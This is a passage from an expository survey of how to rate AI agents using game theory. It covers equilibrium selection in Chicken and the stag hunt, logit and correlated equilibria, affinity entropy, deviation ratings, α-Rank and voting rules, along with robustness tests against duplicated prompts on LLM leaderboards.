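Evidence that agents fail to coordinate, as in a crash, is also a reason to doubt their rankings, but a ranking can change without any risk to the players, as B and C show. Suppose two players take their strategies from different equilibria and the result is not an equilibrium. Then at least one player's strategy was among the best at the equilibrium it came from but is not among the best against what the other player is now doing. The ranking of that player's strategies must therefore differ between the two equilibria.

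The same problem arises in networks of two-player zero-sum games, where each player uses one strategy against several opponents. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021) points out that a player's payoff can differ between equilibria, and that strategies taken from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium when combined.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that theory alone does not predict which of several equilibria the players will reach. Whether separately trained agents fail to coordinate is therefore an empirical question, which a later section discusses.

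### When the choice of equilibrium is harmless

If one strategy dominates another, meaning it earns more against every combination of opponents' strategies, it ranks higher at every Nash equilibrium. This is why the speeding program always ranks below the one that just goes straight. If every player has a strategy that dominates all their others, as free-riding does in a one-shot social dilemma, the game has only one equilibrium, so the choice of equilibrium can't change the ratings.

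Dominance by a single strategy is less helpful. Agent A's dominance did not settle the order of B and C. Repeating the game can also remove dominance. If some partners cooperate only with those who cooperate, free-riding in every round is no longer the best response to every partner, and the folk theorem applies. A rating that is unambiguous in a one-round test may therefore be ambiguous when the same game is played over many rounds.

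Some equilibria differ only in ways that cannot affect a rating. Entering a second copy of the swerving program in Chicken, for example, creates infinitely many equilibria, one for each way of dividing the program's probability of 11/12 between the copies, but the ratings are the same in all of them. The number of equilibria is a poor measure of how unreliable a rating is, because a game with thousands of equilibria may have the same ranking in all of them, while the two pure equilibria of Chicken give opposite rankings.

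## Can a rule for choosing one equilibrium restore a single rating?

If an evaluator adopts a rule that picks one equilibrium, every strategy has a single rating again. But there are several such rules, based on different assumptions about the players, and they can rank the same strategies in opposite orders.

The stag hunt shows this with two players and two strategies. Catching a stag takes both hunters and is worth 4 to each, and a hunter who tries it alone gets 0. Hunting hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does.

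| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| First hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| First hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each player hunts stag with probability 3/4, because hunting stag then earns 4 × 3/4 = 3 on average, the same as hunting hare.

### What each rule assumes

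The highest-welfare rule picks the equilibrium with the largest total payoff. Payoff dominance picks an equilibrium that is at least as good for every player as any other. Both pick stag here, and using either rule means assuming that the players trust each other to aim for the best joint result. Neither rule picks out a single equilibrium in Chicken, where the two pure equilibria have the same total payoff and each driver prefers a different one.

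Risk dominance, which John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed in 1988, favours the equilibrium whose strategies lose least if the players fail to coordinate. The rule compares the product of the players' losses from deviating alone and selects the equilibrium with the larger product. Each hunter would lose 1 by leaving the stag equilibrium and 3 by leaving the hare equilibrium, so the products are 1 and 9, and the rule selects hare. In a symmetric game like this one, this is the same as choosing the strategy with the higher average payoff against a partner who is equally likely to choose either. Stag would earn 2 on average and hare 3. Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance, but Harsanyi changed his mind in 1995.

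The maximum-entropy rule picks the equilibrium that spreads probability most evenly, on the principle of assuming as little as possible. Of the three Nash equilibria, this is the mixed one, where the hunters make different choices from each other in three hunts out of eight.

Two more rules matter for rating AI agents. The first selects the limiting logit equilibrium (LLE), which is found by starting from random play and gradually removing the noise from everyone's choices. The second selects the coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) with maximum entropy, which allows the hunters a shared signal.

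| Rule | What the hunters do | Payoff rating: stag | Payoff rating: hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest welfare, payoff dominance | Both hunt stag | 4 | 3 |
| Risk dominance | Both hunt hare | 0 | 3 |
| Maximum-entropy Nash equilibrium | Each hunts stag 3/4 of the time | 3 | 3 |
| LLE | Both hunt hare | 0 | 3 |
| Maximum-entropy CCE, strictest version | Both hunt stag 3/4 of the time, both hare otherwise | 4 | 3 |

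### Following the noise down

The LLE comes from a model of imperfect choice that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. Players choose better strategies more often, but not always. Player $i$ chooses strategy $a$ with probability

$$x_i(a) = \frac{\exp\left(u_i(a, x_{-i})/\tau\right)}{\sum_b \exp\left(u_i(b, x_{-i})/\tau\right)}$$

where $\tau$ is the amount of noise, or temperature. When every player's probabilities satisfy this equation at once, they form a quantal response equilibrium. At a very high temperature the only solution is for everybody to choose uniformly at random. The evaluator lowers the temperature in small steps, follows the solution as it moves, and takes the Nash equilibrium at the end of the path.

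In the stag hunt, the probability of hunting stag starts at 50 per cent and falls to 42 per cent at $\tau = 4$, 28 per cent at $\tau = 2$ and 6 per cent at $\tau = 1$. Stag is the better choice only if the partner hunts stag more than 75 per cent of the time. Because the path starts below that threshold, hare is always better and the probability of stag never climbs back. The only equilibrium where the probability of stag is 50 per cent or less is the one where both hunt hare.

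The same argument works in any two-by-two coordination game where the players' best replies to a partner who picks each action with equal probability belong to the same equilibrium. Turocy (2005) proved in *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* that paths of this kind lead to the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-by-two games. But Zhang and Hofbauer (2016) show in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2 x 2 coordination games* that they need not. Their exceptions must be games in which these best replies belong to different equilibria.

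Chicken has that feature. If each driver expects the other to swerve half the time, both should swerve, but both swerving isn't an equilibrium. When the drivers are identical, the path forks at a temperature of about 2.4. Along one branch, the two drivers remain equally likely to swerve, and this branch leads to the mixed equilibrium, where swerving and going straight tie. Liu and colleagues report this result for their own procedure.

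The tie depends on the drivers being exactly alike. Suppose the first driver's payoff from a crash is −11 instead of −12. The second driver then swerves more often than the first at every temperature. The mixed equilibrium requires the first driver to swerve more often, so the path ends instead with the first driver going straight and the second swerving. Going straight is now worth +1 in the first car and −12 in the second, compared with −1/12 in both before. A difference of 0.01 in the crash payoff would have the same effect.

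McKelvey and Palfrey proved that the LLE is unique in almost all games, which is much of its appeal for ratings. But as with Nash averaging, uniqueness doesn't make the rating stable.

### Ratings from a correlated equilibrium

Marris and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by choosing among CCEs. A player's regret for a strategy is a sum of payoff differences weighted by the probabilities in the joint distribution. If no regret is positive under either of two distributions, none is positive under a mixture of them, so the CCEs form a convex set. The set of Nash equilibria need not be convex, because Nash equilibria also require players to choose independently. In Chicken, an even mixture of the two pure equilibria is not a Nash equilibrium, because it uses a coin toss to correlate the drivers' choices. Entropy has a single maximum on a convex set, and standard optimization software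 can find it.

In Chicken, the maximum-entropy CCE has the drivers crash about 3 per cent of the time. Marris and colleagues recommend a stricter version that makes players lose as much as possible by committing unilaterally to an action. It finds the lowest achievable bound on regret, which can be negative, and then maximizes entropy just above it. In Chicken that bound is −1/2, and only the fair coin toss reaches it. Under the coin toss, payoff ratings favour going straight but regret ratings favour swerving, so an evaluator who has chosen an equilibrium must still choose which kind of rating to report.

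The method also has to deal with strategies that the equilibrium never uses, because their payoff ratings are undefined. Suppose strategy S dominates A, and A dominates W. The equilibrium puts everything on S, and A and W get no rating although A is clearly better. Marris and colleagues suggest three ways out:

- allow a slightly approximate equilibrium, so that every strategy has some probability;
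- give an unused strategy its worst possible payoff;
- remove the dominating strategies and rate the rest among themselves.

They prefer maximizing entropy to maximizing welfare. Entropy rises infinitely steeply as a probability increases from zero, so with any slack at all, the maximum-entropy solution gives every combination some weight. Maximizing welfare would not do this. However, the ratings of weak strategies then depend on extremely rare cases, and computing them can require very high precision. More slack eases the problem, but with enough slack the solution becomes the uniform distribution and the rating becomes the plain average.

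The researchers applied a version with a little slack to results from the 2018/19 Premier League season. One player picked the home club, another picked the away club and a third picked the venue whose team it expected to win. Leicester and Crystal Palace, both mid-table sides, got top away ratings. Both were in a cycle of clubs that included Manchester City, the only team to beat Liverpool, which probably explains why they ranked higher in the equilibrium ratings than in the league table.

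The strict version does well in the stag hunt because the shared signal means nobody hunts stag alone. Independently built agents may have no such signal. The rule suits an evaluator who wants to know how strategies perform when coordination works, but it provides little information about agents that have to guess what the others will do.

### Why copies break these rules

A robust rating should not change when someone enters a strategy twice. In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris and colleagues acknowledge that payoff ratings don't guarantee this outside two-player zero-sum games. Liu and colleagues show the problem by duplicating "straight" for both drivers in Chicken. The entropies below are sums over both drivers, in natural logarithms, with any weight on "straight" split evenly between its copies.

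| Equilibrium | Original game | "Straight" listed twice for both drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0.574 | 0.689 |
| One goes straight, one swerves | 0 | 0.693 |

A driver who always goes straight can now choose at random between two identical options, and the maximum-entropy rule counts this as randomness even though the driving hasn't changed. The rule therefore no longer selects the mixed equilibrium, and it doesn't select a single replacement because the two pure equilibria tie. If only the first driver's list contains the copy, the rule selects the equilibrium where she goes straight, and her rating for going straight rises from −1/12 to +1.

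The LLE has the same weakness because its path starts from a uniform choice over the list. If the list contains four copies of the stag hunter and one of the hare hunter, each player starts by hunting stag with probability 4/5. That is above the threshold of 3/4, so the path now leads to stag instead of hare, and the payoff rating of stag rises from 0 to 4.

### Affinity entropy

Liu and colleagues fix this by changing the measure of entropy. They first calculate how different two strategies $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are for player $i$, by averaging the squared difference in payoff over all the other players' choices:

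$$D_{\alpha\beta} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(u_i(\alpha, a_{-i}) - u_i(\beta, a_{-i})\right)^2\right], \qquad K_{\alpha\beta} = \exp\left(-\frac{D_{\alpha\beta}}{(2\sigma)^2}\right)$$

The similarity kernel $K$ is 1 for exact copies and close to 0 for strategies that differ a lot, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. The researchers then define affinity entropy. In the version they use, it is

$$H_a(x) = 1 - \sum_i (Ux)_i^2$$

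where $U$ is the matrix $K$ with each column scaled to length 1.

Take one copy of A and two of B, with A and B quite different. The scaled columns for the two Bs each contain $1/\sqrt{2}$ twice, so the formula reduces to

$$H_a(x) = 1 - x_A^2 - (x_{B1} + x_{B2})^2$$

Only the combined weight of the two Bs matters. The maximum gives one half to A and the other half to the Bs, divided between them in any way. Maximizing ordinary entropy would instead give the Bs two thirds in total.

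The definition comes from four requirements. The entropy must be finite and never negative. It must have a gradient that an optimizer can follow. Its maximum must share the weight equally between groups of copies, allow any split within a group, and have the same value as if there were no copies. The entropy must also take little computation to estimate and let evaluators define redundancy in their own way.

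To choose a Nash equilibrium, Liu and colleagues find a distribution $t$ that maximizes affinity entropy and use it as the starting point of the path instead of the uniform distribution. At each temperature, a player then chooses strategy $a$ with probability proportional to

$$t_i(a)\,\exp\left(u_i(a, x_{-i})/\tau\right)$$

Copies have identical payoffs and share a fixed total starting weight, so at every step of the path their combined probability equals what a single entry would have had. In Chicken with "straight" duplicated, the procedure still reaches the original mixed equilibrium and the strategies still tie. For a CCE, the researchers use the same starting distribution and choose the equilibrium closest to it.

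The kernel compares strategies only by what they earn for the player who uses them. In the king-of-the-hill game, the prompt player earns the absolute size of the judge's preference. If two prompts produced exactly opposite preferences between every pair of models, they would earn the player the same amounts, so the kernel would treat them as copies even though they favour different models.

### Five hundred copied prompts

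The researchers tested the method by trying to move Gemini 1.5 Pro down from the top of the rankings. They added up to 500 copies of prompts on which it did badly against the other models to the original 500 prompts. They chose which prompts to copy at random, giving those on which it did worst the highest chance of selection.

Before the researchers added any copies, the equilibrium rankings were close to Elo, with a few models a place or two higher or lower. With 250 copies, Gemini had already fallen well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first under both equilibrium ratings even with all 500. When the researchers replaced affinity entropy with ordinary entropy, the equilibrium rankings shifted too, so choosing a unique equilibrium was not enough to keep them stable.

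The guarantee covers only exact copies. The researchers also tested up to 1,000 copies with random noise of up to 0.01 added to their payoffs. The equilibrium rankings changed gradually, while Elo became steadily more distorted. The kernel explains little of this result, because the researchers chose a width so narrow that the formula gives a noisy copy a similarity close to zero. Adding many paraphrased prompts would be an easier attack in practice, and their payoffs could differ by much more than 0.01.

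They also checked whether their selected Nash equilibrium was less risky than the 127 approximate equilibria they had found in their search for conflicting ratings. First, each player used its strategy from one equilibrium while the others picked theirs at random from all 128. Many of the equilibria did badly when the players failed to coordinate. Then the researchers let the players' beliefs shift over 10,000 steps towards equilibria with higher payoffs. The selected equilibrium gave the highest total payoff against the resulting beliefs, without leaving any player much worse off than the others.

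This is encouraging but limited evidence for risk dominance. The 127 are not a representative sample, and a safer equilibrium might be missing. The procedure also follows the idea behind Harsanyi and Selten's criterion but not their exact definition.

### Does anyone play the chosen equilibrium?

A rule can make the rating unique without making it a correct prediction, because the definition of a Nash equilibrium doesn't require players to follow an evaluator's rule. Researchers who compare equilibria with observed play face the same problem. For games with several Nash equilibria, *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) uses whichever one fits the data best, and calls this an "oracle selection" because nobody could make it without seeing the data first.

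Agents' attitudes to risk can also change which equilibrium they reach. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) analyses large populations in games where the most rewarding equilibrium is not the safest. In the long run, sufficiently risk-averse agents settle on the safest equilibrium, and sufficiently risk-seeking agents settle on the most rewarding one. A selection rule that ignores attitudes to risk would pick the same equilibrium for both populations, so it would be wrong about one of them.

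The outcome also depends on what agents can observe. The logit model assumes that players know the others' average behaviour and make mistakes only in responding to it. In *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*, Osawa (2026) studies agents who see only a few others before choosing. In the stag hunt, someone who sees three hunters will go for stag only if all three did, since one hare hunter lowers the expected payoff of stag to 2.67. If 1 per cent of the population switches to hare, about 3 per cent will choose it next time, and hare eventually takes over. With a sample of five, one hare hunter leaves stag worth 3.2, so stag hunting can survive. Osawa proves that for small enough samples a game of this type has a single equilibrium, which approaches the risk-dominant one as the remaining noise disappears.

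Learners may also be unable to follow the path to the LLE. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) shows that as players become more sensitive to payoffs, their adjustments to one another can become unstable. The path may also turn back, and learners would then have to stop or jump to a different solution. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) cites behavioural studies of repeated coordination in which the outcome depended on the group's history, which a rule based only on the payoff table cannot capture.

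Selection rules sometimes match behaviour. Liu and colleagues note that LLEs have approximated how people play in some experiments. Leonardos and colleagues prove that in networks of zero-sum games, agents using a standard learning method reach the same quantal response equilibrium from any random starting mix, as long as they all keep exploring. We can therefore predict which equilibrium these agents will reach, but only if we know how they learn and how much each one explores.

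False predictions matter less for a leaderboard, which uses the equilibrium only to set weights. The usual alternative is a plain average, whose weights depend on which entries someone chose to include. An explicit rule at least lets others check the weights, and under the better rules, duplicate entries don't affect the result.

Liu and colleagues illustrate a problem that averages can cause by simulating developers who keep releasing models designed to top the ratings. Under Elo, the models increasingly specialized in whichever skill the initial prompts over-represented. Under the equilibrium ratings, they remained more balanced. The simulated models are only lists of skill levels, so the simulation shows how the incentive works but doesn't measure its effect on real developers.

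The convention has its own drawbacks. Liu and colleagues find that a small subset of prompts that separate the strongest models heavily influences the ratings. Ignoring repetition can also discard useful information. If a thousand people ask for help with the same spreadsheet formula, a company choosing a model for them should probably count that prompt a thousand times. Liu and colleagues concede that treating repeated votes as redundant goes against the spirit of voting theory, where each vote is supposed to count.

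## Can agents be rated without choosing an equilibrium?

An evaluator can avoid choosing an equilibrium by rating agents on something that doesn't depend on that choice. Deviation ratings use the players' regrets, which can be the same at many equilibria. α-Rank uses the time that evolving populations spend on each strategy, and voting methods use only the order in which agents finish. Once the evaluator has settled the details, each method gives one answer for any payoff table, but the methods' answers differ for Chicken.

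### Deviation ratings

A rule such as maximum entropy can select a different equilibrium after someone enters a copy of a strategy. In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris and colleagues get around this by selecting a list of regrets, one for each strategy of each player, and accepting any coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) that produces the list. Player $i$'s rating for strategy $a_i'$ is

$$r_i(a_i') = \sum_a x^*(a)\left[u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\right]$$

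where $a$ runs over all combinations of strategies and $x^*$ is a joint distribution over them. This is the regret rating from the first section written out in full, so at a CCE the best possible rating is 0.

The algorithm looks for regrets that are as low as possible:

1. Find a joint distribution that makes the largest regret, over all players and strategies, as small as it can be.
2. Some strategies will have exactly this regret in every solution. Record it as their rating and hold them to it from now on.
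3. Repeat with the remaining strategies until all of them have ratings.

A regret is a sum of probabilities, each multiplied by a fixed payoff difference, so each round is a linear programme that standard software can solve quickly. Every round settles at least one strategy, so there are never more rounds than strategies.

A linear programme can have many solutions but only one optimal value. The ratings are optimal values, so they are unique even when the equilibrium isn't. This also protects them against copies, because entering a strategy twice only repeats an existing regret, which leaves the largest regret unchanged. Entropy does change when a strategy is copied, as earlier sections showed.

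The three agents and two tasks from the section on zero-sum games show the difference. Agent A scored 0 on both tasks, B scored −1 and −2, and C scored −2 and −1. In the first round, the lowest achievable bound is 0, which requires always choosing A but leaves the weight $q$ on task 1 free. B's regret is $q-2$ and C's is $-1-q$. The larger of the two is smallest when $q = 1/2$, so both get −1.5. If task 2 is entered twice, task 1 still gets half the weight, and the two copies can split the other half in any way, so there are infinitely many equilibria, all with the same ratings. Under Nash averaging, the same copy moved B to −5/3 and C to −4/3.

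Marris and colleagues state that in two-player zero-sum games their ratings equal Nash averages, apart from a constant. They argue that the evaluator's choice of equilibrium doesn't matter because all equilibria of such a game have the same value. The example shows that this isn't quite right, since equal value doesn't guarantee equal ratings for agents that no equilibrium uses. The discrepancy in this case reflects well on the new method.

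The ratings can still jump when the data barely change, as the Nash averages did when A's score on task 2 rose by 0.01.

Marris and colleagues prove several other useful properties of deviation ratings. A strategy that does at least as well as another against every combination of opponents never gets a lower rating. Strategies that the equilibrium never uses still get a rating, which was not always possible with payoff ratings. An agent that randomly imitates other agents on the list gets the corresponding average of their ratings and does not change anyone else's. To illustrate this last property, they added many mixed strategies that mostly played paper to a variant of rock-paper-scissors. The plain average then favoured scissors, while the deviation ratings remained tied.

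### The coin toss in Chicken

Let $w_1$ be the probability that only the first driver swerves, $w_2$ the probability that only the second does, $b$ the probability that both do and $c$ the probability of a crash. The regrets are:

| | Swerve | Go straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver | $-w_2 + 11c$ | $b - 11w_1$ |
| Second driver | $-w_1 + 11c$ | $b - 11w_2$ |

The two regrets for swerving average $-(w_1+w_2)/2 + 11c$, which can't be lower than −1/2. Both equal −1/2 only if the drivers never crash, never both swerve, and take turns so that $w_1 = w_2 = 1/2$, which is the fair coin toss from earlier sections. Swerving therefore gets −0.5 in the first round. This leaves nothing to adjust in the second round, so going straight gets −5.5.

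These are also the plain averages, but the two methods give different results when someone adds copies of a program to the list. With twelve copies of the swerving program and one that goes straight, the plain average is −1/13 for swerving and 0 for going straight, which reverses the order. The deviation ratings stay at −0.5 and −5.5. They are also less sensitive to small differences between the drivers than the limiting logit equilibrium was. Changing the first driver's crash payoff from −12 to −11 only raises her rating for going straight from −5.5 to −5.

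The weak point is the reliance on the coin, because the drivers have to coordinate perfectly. Traffic lights help real drivers do this, but two agents that different companies built and deployed separately may have no such signal.

The ranking also depends on the signal. A driver who ignores the coin faces an opponent who goes straight half the time, so swerving is clearly better. Without a signal, the opponent might swerve more than eleven times in twelve, and then going straight is better.

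It is also debatable whether the method avoids choosing. It prefers equilibria in which players would lose the most by deviating, though it doesn't single one out. Marris and colleagues defend this preference by arguing that such equilibria are the most stable and tend to give higher payoffs. In the stag hunt, the preference leads to a compromise between payoff dominance and risk dominance. At the strictest CCE, hunting stag and hunting hare both get −0.75.

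### Four models in first place

The researchers tried their method on August 2024 data from LiveBench, a benchmark that scores language models on 18 tasks. They turned the scores into a game with three players. Two players each pick a model and earn its score minus the score of the other player's model. The third picks a task and earns the absolute value of that difference, which favours tasks that separate the models over tasks that all of them fail.

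Elo and the plain average gave nearly identical results. Under the deviation ratings, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first. A breakdown by task suggests they tied because they have different strengths. Claude stood out at generating code, for example, and Gemini at summarizing. Marris and colleagues think a tie is the right answer, because you can't rank such models against each other without further assumptions about what matters.

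That seems reasonable for a general leaderboard, but it isn't much help to a company buying one model for a known purpose. The models are also long out of date, so the result is useful mainly as an illustration.

On Atari games, the three-player version ranked three agents joint first out of 20. Human players came 18th by plain average but seventh by deviation rating, because they did relatively well on games that were difficult for the programs.

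The researchers also tested whether the ratings are a good guide for developers. They started with eight random strategies per player, then repeatedly rated the strategies and replaced the worst quarter with new random ones. In a three-player version of Kuhn poker, both the plain average and the deviation ratings brought the population closer to an equilibrium of the full game. In Sheriff, a general-sum negotiation game, only the deviation ratings did. Average payoffs fell by about the same amount under both methods. A developer who uses deviation ratings to choose agents may therefore end up with ones that are harder to exploit, but shouldn't expect them to earn more.

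### How α-Rank works

In *α-Rank*, Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019) do not assume that players are in equilibrium. They point out that learning agents often cycle or behave chaotically instead of settling down, and they ask which strategies survive in the long run.

The starting point is the response graph, in which each node is a combination of pure strategies, one per player. An arrow runs from one node to another if one player can make that change by switching strategy and earn at least as much as before. Following the arrows eventually leads to a group of nodes with no arrows leading out. In rock-paper-scissors, the players cycle forever within such a group. If the group is a single node, it is a pure Nash equilibrium.

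In Chicken, the arrows lead away from the crash and from the node where both drivers swerve, and end at the two nodes where exactly one swerves. Play can get stuck at either of these, and the graph alone gives no reason to prefer one. Omidshafiei and colleagues acknowledge that this is the selection problem again. They solve it by adding a little noise, so that the players occasionally leave a node even when no arrow leads out of it.

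The noise comes from a model of evolution. Each player is represented by a population of $m$ individuals, who all use the same strategy most of the time. Very rarely, one of them mutates to a different strategy. Individuals then compare payoffs and copy each other. Someone using strategy $\tau$ copies someone using $\sigma$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\alpha(f_\tau - f_\sigma)}}$$

where $f_\tau$ and $f_\sigma$ are the payoffs of the two strategies against what the other populations are currently doing. The number $\alpha$ is the strength of selection. At $\alpha = 0$ payoffs have no effect on who copies whom, and at high values individuals almost always copy the more successful strategy.

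Mutations are so rare that each mutant either takes over its population or dies out before the next one appears. If the mutant's payoff is higher than everyone else's by $\Delta$, it takes over with probability

$$\rho = \frac{1 - e^{-\alpha\Delta}}{1 - e^{-m\alpha\Delta}}$$

which is known as its fixation probability. When the payoffs are equal, it is $1/m$. With 50 individuals and $\alpha = 0.1$, a mutant that earns 1 more than the rest takes over 9.6 per cent of the time. One that earns the same does so 2 per cent of the time, and one that earns 1 less does so 0.07 per cent of the time.

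These probabilities describe how the populations move between nodes. Because every move is possible, the share of time the populations spend at each node settles in the long run to a single set of values, called the stationary distribution. α-Rank uses these shares as scores.

The computation takes polynomial time in the number of nodes, so it is practical for general-sum games even when finding a Nash equilibrium is not. The researchers ranked 56 snapshots of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, taken at different points in its training. The last snapshot ranked highest, with a score of 0.39, but one from 86 per cent of the way through training ranked above several later ones. Among seven versions of AlphaGo, the strongest received the entire score and the other six tied at zero, although some of those six were much better than others.

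### What changes an α-Rank score

In Chicken, when selection is strong, the populations spend half their time at each of the two nodes where only one driver swerves, so each driver swerves half the time, and swerving and going straight get equal scores. That result assumes a separate population for each driver. For symmetric two-player games, Omidshafiei and colleagues use one population whose members play each other, which gives a very different result.

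With one population, when a mutant meets a driver who makes the opposite choice, the one who goes straight earns 1 and the one who swerves earns −1. The model compares only these payoffs, so going straight always has an advantage of 2. The comparison leaves out the −12 that each driver gets when both go straight. The figures below are for populations of 50.

| Selection strength α | Time spent swerving, one population per car | Time spent swerving, one population in all |
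|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 55% | 48% |
| 0.01 | 62% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 50% | less than 0.01% |
| 1 | 50% | less than 0.01% |

The ratings also depend on α. With separate populations, swerving ranks first when α is 0.01 and ties when α is 1. In the paper's biased version of rock-paper-scissors, all three strategies score a third when α is very low or high, but the Paper strategy leads at intermediate values. Since α multiplies the payoffs, counting them in pence instead of pounds has the same effect as making α a hundred times larger.

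The researchers recommend starting with a small α and increasing it until the ranking stops changing. This works well when the payoff differences are large, but near-ties can cause problems. Suppose the first driver gets 1.01 instead of 1 for going straight while the other swerves. With one population per car, she goes straight 62 per cent of the time at α = 1 and 99 per cent at α = 10. An evaluator who stopped at 1 would therefore report a much smaller lead than one who continued to 10.

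Adding copies of a program also changes the scores, as Marris and colleagues point out. If each driver's list includes two copies of the program that goes straight, there are four equally good nodes instead of two. The program that swerves still gets half of the time, but each copy of the other program gets only a quarter, so swerving now ranks above going straight instead of tying with it. Noise in the estimated payoffs is another complication, which a later section covers.

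α-Rank measures how well a strategy survives, not necessarily how well it serves the people who use it. A strategy that spreads by beating its neighbours can take over a population and leave everyone worse off, as the right-hand column of the table shows.

### Letting the tasks vote

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, cited earlier for its criticism of Nash averaging, proposes treating evaluation as an election. The agents are the candidates. Each task is a voter that ranks the agents from best to worst, and a voting rule combines the rankings. When agents play each other, each match can be a voter instead.

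The paper's example is a contest with five events and three agents:

| Agent | Event 1 | Event 2 | Events 3 and 4 | Event 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| B | 2nd | 3rd | 3rd | 1st |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 1st | 2nd |

C beats A in three of the five events and also beats B in three. An agent that beats every rival head to head is called a Condorcet winner. Some voting rules always elect a Condorcet winner if there is one, but others don't. The Borda count, which gives two points for first place and one for second, leaves A and C tied on 6. Elo also gives them equal ratings.

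The researchers compared nine rules and prefer one called maximal lotteries. It sets up a zero-sum game in which two players each choose an agent, and the payoff is the number of voters who prefer the first agent minus the number who prefer the second. The equilibrium of this game is a probability distribution over the winning agents. To get a full ranking, the researchers remove the winners and solve the game again for the remaining agents. The method is mathematically close to Nash averaging, but its payoffs are vote margins instead of scores, and every task counts toward them.

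The results are steadier than those of Nash averaging. On 54 Atari games, all nine rules ranked the program Rainbow first, and only one of the eight programs changed its position relative to the others between rules. When the researchers added a human and a random player, the order of the original eight hardly changed. All nine rules also ranked GPT-4 first among the 25 language models in AgentBench.

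They also tested whether the rankings predict game results, using 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of shifting alliances. They ranked the human players using all but 3,000 of the games, checked the rankings against those 3,000, and repeated this with 50 random splits. The Copeland voting rule, which counts how many rivals each player beats head to head, made the fewest errors and did significantly better than Elo. The Borda count, another voting rule, did significantly worse than Elo.

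### Which copies votes protect against

Three of the nine rules, including maximal lotteries but not the Borda count, protect against copies of agents. Suppose a copy of B, the weakest agent, enters the five-event contest and always finishes just behind the original. With four agents, the Borda count awards 3, 2, 1 and 0 points in each event. A now gets 10 points and C gets 9, which breaks their tie for first place. C still beats every rival head to head, so maximal lotteries still elect it.

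None of this protects against duplicate tasks, because each copy adds a vote. If the organizers hold the first event in the table three times instead of once, A beats C by four votes to three and becomes the Condorcet winner. Developers who know their model's strengths could exploit this by submitting many similar tasks.

The researchers deliberately let copies of a task affect the ratings. They argue that evaluators otherwise couldn't make an important task count for more. Marris and colleagues think ratings should ignore copies, because anyone can submit any number of prompts to a public leaderboard. Both positions make sense, and which is better depends on who chooses the tasks. A company that samples tasks from its own work has less reason to worry about spam than the operator of an open leaderboard.

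Votes also don't record how much better one agent did than another. This is sometimes a benefit, because the evaluator doesn't have to decide how many points in one Atari game are worth a point in another. But an agent that narrowly wins three tasks and fails disastrously on the other two beats a rival that does well on all five. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* acknowledges that its methods may ignore useful information in the scores.

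Voting can hide large differences in payoff, as the game of Chicken shows. Suppose we treat each possible opponent as a voter for whichever strategy does better against it. The opponent that swerves votes for going straight, which earns 1 instead of 0, and the opponent that goes straight votes for swerving, which earns −1 instead of −12. The vote is tied, even though going straight is better by only 1 in the first case and swerving is better by 11 in the second. It would still be tied if a crash scored −1,000,000, and adding a second copy of the opponent that swerves would then make going straight win.

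Treating each match as a vote is worse. When one driver swerves and the other goes straight, the one who goes straight gets 1 and the other gets −1, so going straight wins every match between the two strategies. A crash between two drivers who both go straight doesn't count for or against either of them.

### Five verdicts on one game

| Method | Swerve | Go straight | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
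| Deviation rating | −0.5 | −5.5 | Swerve |
| α-Rank, one population per car, large α | 1/2 | 1/2 | Tie |
| α-Rank, one population in all, large α | about 0 | about 1 | Go straight |
| Voting, opponents as voters | 1 vote | 1 vote | Tie |
| Voting, matches as voters | no wins | every win | Go straight |

Each row gives a single answer, so the evaluator never has to pick one of Chicken's three equilibria. But the evaluator must choose a method instead, and that choice affects the ranking just as much.

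Much of the disagreement comes from what each method compares. One-population α-Rank and voting by match compare two drivers in the same encounter, so they reward getting more than the other driver. Deviation ratings compare what one driver would get from each of her own choices against the same opponents. Beating the opponent is the same as doing well for yourself in a zero-sum game, but not in Chicken. A person choosing software for her own car should care about what happens to her, not whether the other driver does worse.

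The methods also imply very different crash rates. The drivers never crash under the coin toss behind the deviation ratings, and they almost never crash with one strongly selected population per car. In the single population, nearly everyone goes straight, so nearly every meeting between two members would end in a crash.

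## What happens when agents trained to different equilibria meet?

Agents trained to different equilibria can do much worse together than either did in training, even if both play equilibrium strategies. Suppose two companies each train a pair of driving programs on repeated Chicken, and both pairs learn the fair solution of taking turns to swerve. In the first company's pair, the first car swerves in odd rounds and the second car swerves in even rounds. The second company's pair does the reverse. Within each pair, both drivers average a payoff of 0 and never crash.

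If the first car runs the first company's program and the second car runs the second company's, both cars swerve in odd rounds and go straight in even rounds, so each driver averages −6. Neither company could have found this out by testing its own pair.

### Developers as players

Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, treats deployment as a game. The players are the developers, and each makes a single move by choosing a learning agent to act on its behalf from then on. The agents are in equilibrium if no developer would gain in the long run by deploying a different one. Clifton assumes that each agent pursues exactly what its developer wants, so any failure comes from how the agents interact.

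Ideally the agents would be in equilibrium and maximize a measure of welfare that all the developers accept. But agreeing on the measure isn't enough, because several combinations of agents can maximize it. For example, the two turn-taking schedules are equally good and equally fair, but agents following different schedules crash. Clifton concludes that nobody can judge whether an agent will behave safely without knowing how the other agents work.

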